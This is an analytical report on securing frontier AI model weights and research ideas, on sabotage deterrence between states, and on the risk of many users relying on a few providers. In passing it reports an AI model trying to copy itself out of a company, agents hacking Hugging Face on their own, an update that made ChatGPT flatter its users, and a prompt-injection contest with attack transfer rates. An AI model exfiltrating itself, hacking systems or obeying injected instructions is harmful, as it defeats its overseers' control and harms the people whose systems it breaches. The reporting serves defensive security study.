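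In tests on four models, the detector caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. A thief who knew the seed could hide better by leaking data more slowly. On one model, a leak of about 0.03 bits per token went undetected for all 250 responses in the test. At that rate, stealing 1 terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000. The method therefore protects weights much better than it protects the keys that may unlock them.

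Experts disagree about how useful caps on network traffic are. Some of those RAND interviewed considered them an excellent defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. Caps also don't stop an employee from copying the weights to a drive and walking out with it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

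- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people.

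Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Spending on defences against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a company with excellent software security can still unknowingly hire a spy.

RAND also defines five classes of attacker and a security level to stop each one. The classes describe operations, not fixed groups, because an intelligence agency puts far more effort into some targets than others. The leading states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth.

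| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; encryption; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
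| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, caps on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights even while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage except for production use, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker. To move from SL3 to SL4, a company therefore needs new kinds of defence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

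The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and no one has shown that meeting them would make a company safe.

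### The draft SL5 standard and its costs

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level into requirements for buildings, chips and staff. A non-profit task force published it as a first draft in March, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

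The design puts the weights in an "enclave", a group of machines in a single building. The enclave is part of a wider company network that has no connection to the internet. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Staff must move anything larger on encrypted drives. The enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and programmers can't work in it interactively.

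The buildings need shielding, because computers give off radio signals that a spy could use to reconstruct data. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times and escort everyone else. The chips must encrypt data that passes between them and protect their memory even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the server's main processor to help isolate its memory.

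The draft also covers more than RAND's report did. It is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and it requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks, although it says no known screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

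The largest cost may be lost sales. A company could not sell ordinary access to a model protected this way, because a network without outside connections can't serve the public. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI does most of its research, because such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. A company that depends on customers for income would have to keep its best model off the market or accept weaker security.

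Research would also slow down. Engineers would have to test and sign the code before trying even a quick change on the protected model. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally exchange far more data than the caps would allow. The draft's only suggestion, which is admittedly speculative, is to carry drives between sites once a day.

Some of the spending has to start years before anyone needs the protection, because chipmakers take years to add security features and a shielded data centre is hard to build quickly. The task force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months is longer than the recent average lag between closed and open-weight models, so a company that waited to decide until it had a dangerous model might finish the switch after others had already released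 a similar open-weight model.

### Where the companies stand

The most detailed company account of such protections is Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025). It reports more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic had also introduced "preliminary" caps on outgoing data, which it hoped eventually to make tight enough that it would probably detect a thief before the whole model was stolen.

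Anthropic designed these measures mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Its policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes insiders who are sophisticated or work for a state. This scope is close to that of RAND's SL3.

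The essay that quotes the policy argues that Anthropic probably falls short even of this standard. Outsiders can't easily check this, because security also depends on the staff and buildings of the cloud companies that run Claude on their servers, and publishing full details of the defences would help thieves. The essay was written almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's security may have improved since then, but Claude has also become a more attractive target.

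There is less evidence about other developers. RAND found in 2024 that many organisations already had many of the measures for the lower security levels. The task force behind the draft standard for SL5, the top level, includes security engineers from frontier AI companies and treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029, so it would be surprising if any of those companies had already reached it. The leading companies may therefore be reasonably well protected against a criminal gang, but it isn't safe to assume that they could stop a major intelligence service.

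Members of a forum used Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026, which is a warning about the outer defences. They apparently never reached the weights, which is consistent with Anthropic guarding the weights more closely than the hosted service.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked by 2024. RAND's examples are a Meta model, whose weights appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had already been sharing its model with selected researchers, so that leak did not require a break-in. Neither case shows that a state or criminal gang has stolen the weights of a closely guarded model.

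The lack of a confirmed theft of that kind is weak evidence that none has happened. Skilled intruders often stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state could run a stolen model in secret, and a company that discovered the theft might prefer not to tell its customers.

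Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft would have a one-in-five chance of becoming public. If no theft has been reported, that estimate should fall only to about 17 percent. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, because they would be more likely than a state to sell it or post it online. If a criminal theft had a four-in-five chance of becoming public, the same 20 percent estimate would fall to about 5 percent.

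### Why ideas are harder to protect

A thief who steals a model gets one finished product, but stolen research methods can help a rival build the next model and the one after that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), warns that stealing such methods could save an adversary years of work. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could train a model with roughly a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

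Stolen training methods are useful mainly to a thief with money and chips. A criminal gang that learns how to train a frontier model still can't afford to do it, but it could rent enough chips to run a stolen one. A large state or a competing company can use both the methods and a stolen model.

A cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect an idea. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes, which a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would allow out in less than a minute. An important method may fit into a few sentences, which a researcher can memorize without copying anything. The same idea may also be in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of colleagues, so securing any single file would not protect it.

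Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways ideas can leak. The experts they consulted considered those that involve people, such as careless conversations and conference talks, highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, and software can't prevent most of these leaks.

The report sets out five levels of protection for ideas, matched to the same five classes of attacker:

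- Levels 1 and 2 consist of ordinary good security practice and put little burden on staff.
- Level 3 adds formal rules about which information is secret, separate parts of the computer network, checks on suppliers and a programme to detect disloyal insiders.
- Levels 4 and 5 may involve shielded offices for separate teams, government-standard background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help to achieve them.

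From level 2 upwards, the main method is to let fewer people know all the secrets. Suppose a training recipe depends on ten secret techniques and each of five teams knows two of them. A spy in one team can give away only a fifth of the recipe. But no team can see how its techniques interact with the other eight, so the company may miss improvements and take longer to find faults. Restricting access to ideas hinders research more than restricting access to weights, because most researchers can do their jobs without copying the weights but not without talking to colleagues.

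A company might aim for SL4 for its weights but only level 2 for its ideas if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. That could make sense against attackers who lack chips, but it would leave the company's ideas, which are the more lasting advantage, poorly protected against a rival with plenty of chips.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said he had uploaded it to his personal account on Google's cloud service. The secrets concerned the supercomputing systems Google uses to train and run AI, not model weights. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for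 stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for Chinese needs.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Economic espionage required proof that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding had applied for a Chinese government talent programme, but Chhabria saw no sign that he had meant to hand Google's secrets to Chinese officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

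Each of those seven counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

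In this case, an employee uploaded files to a cloud account over about 11 months. SL3 measures should catch this kind of insider theft, which involved none of the advanced methods that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. The conviction came almost three years after the last upload. If the computing needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it had fallen about twentyfold by then, so most of the advantage a rival could have gained from the secrets would have come before the verdict.

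## Whether fewer holders make theft and sabotage more likely

No AI company has shown that it can keep out a major intelligence service, so the risk of theft depends partly on how many companies have something worth stealing. With fewer holders, there are fewer targets to protect and more money to protect each one. But each target is also more valuable, which gives attackers a reason to try harder.

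### The risk with one holder and with five

Suppose *n* companies hold similar models, and each has the same independent chance *p* of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 10 percent, the risk of at least one theft is 10 percent with one holder and 41 percent with five. One theft may be enough to spread the capability, because the thief can pass on copies. Merging five holders into one would make theft more likely only if the extra attention raised the single holder's risk above 41 percent.

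Attackers could cause a fourfold increase in risk without working any harder. Suppose they used to divide their effort equally among five companies and now aim all of it at one. If they make five independent attempts on that company, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent. A defence that stops one attempt will often stop the next, so redirected effort alone would probably leave the risk somewhere between 10 and 41 percent. That range doesn't account for the larger prize, which would raise the risk, or the pooled security budget, which would lower it.

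Some attackers may not have to divide their effort among holders. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a shared store of AI models, on their own in July 2026, so attackers need not be human. Attackers who can run many agents could go after every holder at once, which strengthens the case for having fewer holders.

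The formula assumes that the five companies have equal security and no weaknesses in common. The table shows what happens when those assumptions change.

| Five holders | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has a 10 percent risk, all independent | 41% |
| Four have a 5 percent risk and one has 40 percent | 51% |
| All have a 5 percent risk | 23% |
| Each has a 10 percent risk, including 6 percent from one shared supplier | 24% |

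When one company's security is much weaker than the others', that company accounts for most of the risk. Raising its security to their level would cut the risk from 51 to 23 percent without a merger. IFP, an American think tank, wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and to test them in a government facility. Such guidelines would help most if they applied to the companies with the weakest security.

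Shared suppliers weaken the case for merging, because a thief who can reach all five companies through one supplier already has something close to a single target. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the example of baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep working even when it is switched off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's supply, so someone who tampered with its chips could get into many companies' machines.

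The formula also treats every theft as equally harmful. A merged project could pool the five companies' chips and might get further ahead than any of them would alone. If the theft of its model did twice as much damage, the merger would break even at a theft risk of about 20 percent instead of 41.

### The proposal for a single Western project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Others have debated whether Western countries should merge all their leading AI projects into one.

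Supporters of merging AI projects argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Each additional project also adds people who know the secrets and might leak them or spy. A single project would have one security system to maintain and more money to spend on it, and the government would probably protect it more closely.

Opponents of a single project expect it to be attacked more heavily and earlier, before its defences are ready. They also doubt that it would be much easier to guard than several. Some weaknesses increase with the number of projects, but others increase with the number of employees and buildings, and a merged project would have many of both. The government could instead protect several companies or require all of them to meet a high security standard. Many opponents worry less about theft than about how much power the project would have.

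Harris and Harris, of the American company Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the United States could build and protect a national project. They favour much tighter security but warn that essential equipment takes years to obtain and that nobody can add good security at the last minute. A government that announced a merger before building the secure sites would be showing rivals what to target while its defences were still weak.

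The weakest-link argument is right about the chance that at least one company loses a model, but it assumes that the weakest company's security stays weak. A government could strengthen that security, at a cost that depends on the level of protection. Several companies can afford to keep out criminals, but the shielded buildings and constant supervision needed to resist a state's top-priority operations would be very expensive to duplicate at five companies.

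A merger would also protect against some thieves better than others. Better security could keep a model from gangs and smaller states, even if they wanted it more. But China has more skill and resources than almost any other potential thief, and a single American project would give it a very strong motive to steal. Merging is therefore a more promising way to keep a model from spreading widely than to protect an American lead over China.

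Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company. In an earlier investigation, company insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. This is weaker evidence than a documented case, because the sources are anonymous and no such theft has become public. If they are right, changing the number of holders would do little by itself to prevent theft. For example, if each holder had an 80 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, a single holder would probably lose them, and at least one of five almost certainly would. A merged project might also inherit any spies the companies already employed.

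### What a thief gains, and for how long

A stolen model is worth less as other models catch up. For a follower that would otherwise have to build its own or wait for someone to publish one, the gain is roughly

months gained = capability lag − age of the model at the theft − time to get it running

If a follower trails by six months, steals a model one month after release and takes another month to get it running, it gains four months. It gains more if it steals the model before release. Only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for the first six weeks, so a thief who stole it at the start of that period could have gained up to six weeks more than one who waited for the announcement. If a merged project were further ahead, the follower would trail by more, and each theft would gain it more time.

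The leader keeps improving its models, so a thief has to keep stealing them to stay level. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could keep up with the United States through repeated theft even if its own AI industry fell behind. They give this as one reason to doubt that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate the world.

The thief also needs chips to run each copy of the model. This hardly limits someone planning a few break-ins, but it seriously limits a country that wants AI agents to do the work of a large research institute.

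A few months can still be enough for an attacker who needs the model only once. A gang might use it to find software flaws and exploit them before defenders can fix them. The later release of an equally good open-weight model would not undo the damage.

A state's short lead over its rivals could become decisive if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully automated research an "intelligence recursion", because each generation of AI would build the next. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a decade's research might be done in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

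A thief who stole the weights as this process began would catch up with the leader, but only briefly if the thief had far fewer chips. Suppose the leader made five years' progress in six months, the speed of research were proportional to the number of chips, and the thief had a tenth as many. The thief would make only six months' progress in that time. The theft would be worth much more to a state with nearly as many chips as the leader.

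A thief could also stop the leader from improving its models. National security professionals described such a plan to Harris and Harris. China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. It would then steal what it needed, secretly sabotage the company's research and give the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. Nothing public shows that China is preparing to do this. A stolen model loses value mainly because the leader builds better ones, but under this plan it would stay near the frontier for as long as the sabotage worked.

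### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that states would disable any rival project that seemed about to give one country dominance through superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

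MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of hitting back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival finishes its AI project, because it might be unable to resist the rival afterwards. The hope is that states will expect this and not try for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss what would provoke them, agree on a series of increasingly serious responses and let each other inspect AI projects.

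On this theory, merging the leading companies could be dangerous even if it improved their security. A single national project would look more like an attempt at dominance than several competing companies do, and saboteurs might need to attack fewer sites. Opponents of a merger have suggested that China might respond by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips.

### How easy data centres are to disable

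Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. In November 2024, Harris and Harris visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals to assess its vulnerability. One of the former soldiers said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months, and possibly a year.

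They estimated that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for more than six months. They withheld the method, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They also reported that simple, cheap additions to the building could block the least expensive versions of the attack. Other weaknesses would take longer to fix. Many critical parts have waiting lists of several years, and some come mainly from China, which could delay replacements.

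In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged several of Amazon's separate zones in Bahrain. In the Emirates, Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three zones.

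The attack supports the claim that repairs can take six months, although a war zone is an unusually hard place to make them. It also shows the value of keeping copies elsewhere, since the data permanently lost in the Emirates was held in a single zone. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the country is now considering underground data centres, so the MAIM theory may not be able to rely for long on data centres being hard to bury.

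### Whether the threat would work

A state that threatens sabotage to deter a rival has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it often won't know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more, and DeepSeek's R1 took senior American officials by surprise in January 2025. A state might attack a harmless programme to expand cloud computing, or fail to notice a breakthrough until it was too late to act. Spying closely enough to tell the difference would give the spies a chance to steal the research.

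Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that inspections would give states better information. They are right about the wider danger, but they don't show that sabotage would deter anyone before inspections are in place. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its work from inspectors.

Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation of AI without human help. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested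 how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a blackout caused by a cyberattack, whereas outsiders may struggle to tell whether researchers still direct their AI systems or merely approve what the systems propose.

Even a state that knew when to act might not dare to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to bombing a large, scattered industry, but it is weaker if one project does its most important work at a few sites, or if a saboteur only has to corrupt a training run. Secret sabotage is also less likely to start a war, although the victim might discover it and retaliate.

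The attack might then only cause a delay, because the victim could rebuild the data centre or train elsewhere. Other critics point out that a country that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may prefer to risk being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because the country would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

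### Strong security and the risk of war

The theory also requires projects to have defences strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains. This level of security falls roughly between RAND's SL3 and its top two levels. A company can't reliably stay at that level, since nobody knows exactly which attackers a given set of defences will stop.

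The SL5 protections that would stop a state from stealing a model could make that state more inclined to attack the building that houses it, because it would have fewer alternatives to force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once projects could resist cyberattacks and secret sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger for countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, which might choose war if they lost hope of either disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models.

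This doesn't make weak security a good policy. It would help only if rivals believed that one country was about to become dominant and were willing to risk war over it, whereas it exposes models to theft every day. Mazarr also thinks superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to strike or submit. This argument will be much less convincing if AI research speeds up as sharply as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

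Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks less useful by hardening, hiding and dispersing equipment and keeping spare capacity. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for a more resilient AI industry, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's advice that states avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

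Spreading a project across several sites reduces the damage from sabotage but can make theft more likely. Suppose each of five sites has an independent 10 percent chance of a disabling attack in a year. The chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a project with one site. But if every site has a working copy of the weights and an independent 10 percent risk of theft, the chance that the weights are stolen from at least one site rises from 10 to 41 percent. This is true even if one company owns all five sites.

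A project can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping spare chips at several sites and loading the weights there only after an attack. It would then have fewer working copies to guard, although the backup sites would need equally strong protection before they could take over. A wartime enemy could also strike several sites on the same night, or exploit one flaw in a component that all of them contain.

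## What fails when many users depend on a few providers

A software fault, a chip shortage, a government order or sabotage by a rival state could cut many users off from an AI model at once. The usual protection is a backup, but it helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original.

Suppose a hospital can use any of *k* AI providers, and each has a chance *q* of being unavailable when the hospital needs it. If the providers fail independently, the chance that all of them are unavailable is q^k. A shared cause with probability *c* that disables all of them at once changes this to

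chance that all fail = c + (1 − c) × q^k ≈ c + q^k

The table uses q = 1 percent and c = 0.1 percent.

| Providers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1% |

With three providers, the shared cause raises the risk from one in a million to about one in a thousand. A second provider still cuts the hospital's risk tenfold, but a third removes only about a tenth of what remains, and a fourth does almost nothing. To reduce its risk further, the hospital would have to choose providers that have less in common. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *c* for AI providers.

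Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold about 80 percent of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Computing power and chip production are also concentrated. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, so a customer with contracts at two AI companies may still depend on one cloud company or one chipmaker.

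Customers can't easily see how many others depend on the same supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes this point about British finance, where many banks might each make a sensible choice of model and all choose the same one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named reliance on a few AI suppliers as one way AI could threaten the financial system.

### Flaws that different models share

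Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

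Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accurate models made similar errors even when different companies built them. Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

The finding has held up in later work on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The standard formula for how many independent opinions *n* correlated ones are worth is

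n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three models it gives about 1.2, so asking all three is only slightly better than asking one.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote explain part of the shortfall. But if 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

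Using different models still helps with some work. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested an old engineering method in which several programs do the same job and the majority result is used. Three programs written by different AI models gave 43 percent of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and five gave 44 percent. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30 percent. The table above shows the same pattern, in which the first backups provide nearly all the benefit and a shared cause of failure limits what more backups can add.

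Buying from more companies may become less useful as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found in experiments with AI trading agents that two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. The paper cautions that features of real markets could strengthen or weaken the effect.

An attacker can deliberately exploit a shared weakness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and files that the agents would read. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

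The team then tested whether the successful attacks also worked on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable, worked on Opus. If an organisation's backup is less robust than its main model, an attack that defeats the main model therefore has a good chance of defeating the backup too. These rates probably overstate the danger outside the contest, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and adapt an attack from one model to another.

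The Windows worms of the early 2000s show how far such an attack can spread. In August 2003, the Blaster worm copied itself between Windows computers through a flaw they all shared. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many owners had not installed it.

Hosted AI models have an advantage here, because the developer can repair a model for all its customers at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The fault affected everyone who used the updated model, and the withdrawal fixed it for all of them. With an open-weight model, each user has to install a repaired version, as Windows owners did in 2003.

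### Outages and physical attacks

On October 19, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia started an outage that lasted about 14.5 hours. The outage stopped the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how three backup systems failed to prevent it.

DynamoDB is a database on which many other Amazon services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon ran three copies of the software that updated DynamoDB's DNS entry, each in a separate zone so that a local failure would leave two running. One copy fell far behind. Another installed a newer list of addresses and began deleting old lists. Before it finished, the slow copy replaced the new list with an old one, which the other copy then deleted. That left the entry empty, and none of the three copies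 could repair it.

Running copies in separate zones protected Amazon against a fire or a power cut, but all three copies had the same software flaw. The flaw could cause a failure only when two copies were working at once, so the redundancy was part of the cause.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours. But by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had a backlog so large that tasks expired before it could finish them, and Amazon had no established recovery procedure for this. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region were also unable to use a common type of login to query one Amazon database product, because the product checked those logins in Virginia.

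The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 did more lasting damage. They disrupted banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took Amazon's whole region there offline.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon acknowledged in September that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain. The damage had exceeded what Amazon's backup design could withstand. Storing data in several zones within one small country protects well against ordinary accidents, but a war can reach all of them. Most customers had moved elsewhere, some by using backups, before the loss became permanent.

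### A shared source of chips

A long halt at TSMC's factories, whether from an earthquake, a blockade or a war, would affect almost every AI provider. A customer would get little help from a second provider, even one that designs its own chips but has TSMC make them.

This kind of failure is slow because chips already in data centres would keep working. But if demand doubled in a year without new chips, providers could meet only about half of it by the end of that year. They would have to raise prices, ration access or offer smaller models, and the customers who could pay least would probably lose access first.

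Other chipmakers could not fill the gap quickly. Huawei makes its chips outside TSMC, but its output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and new factories would need ASML's EUV machines. Building spare capacity before a crisis is expensive because advanced factories cost billions of dollars and must run near full capacity to pay for themselves.

### Orders that cut users off

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons affected users across the government. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

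The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued in court that this was contradictory. The six-month period also suggests how long a large organisation may need to replace a model, even when it has decided to do so and other suppliers are available.

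The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully in designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. That decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

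The Pentagon worried about its own dependence. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national-security tasks. A government that builds its operations on a hosted model needs the developer's continued cooperation. The developer's other customers are also exposed if the government acts against the developer.

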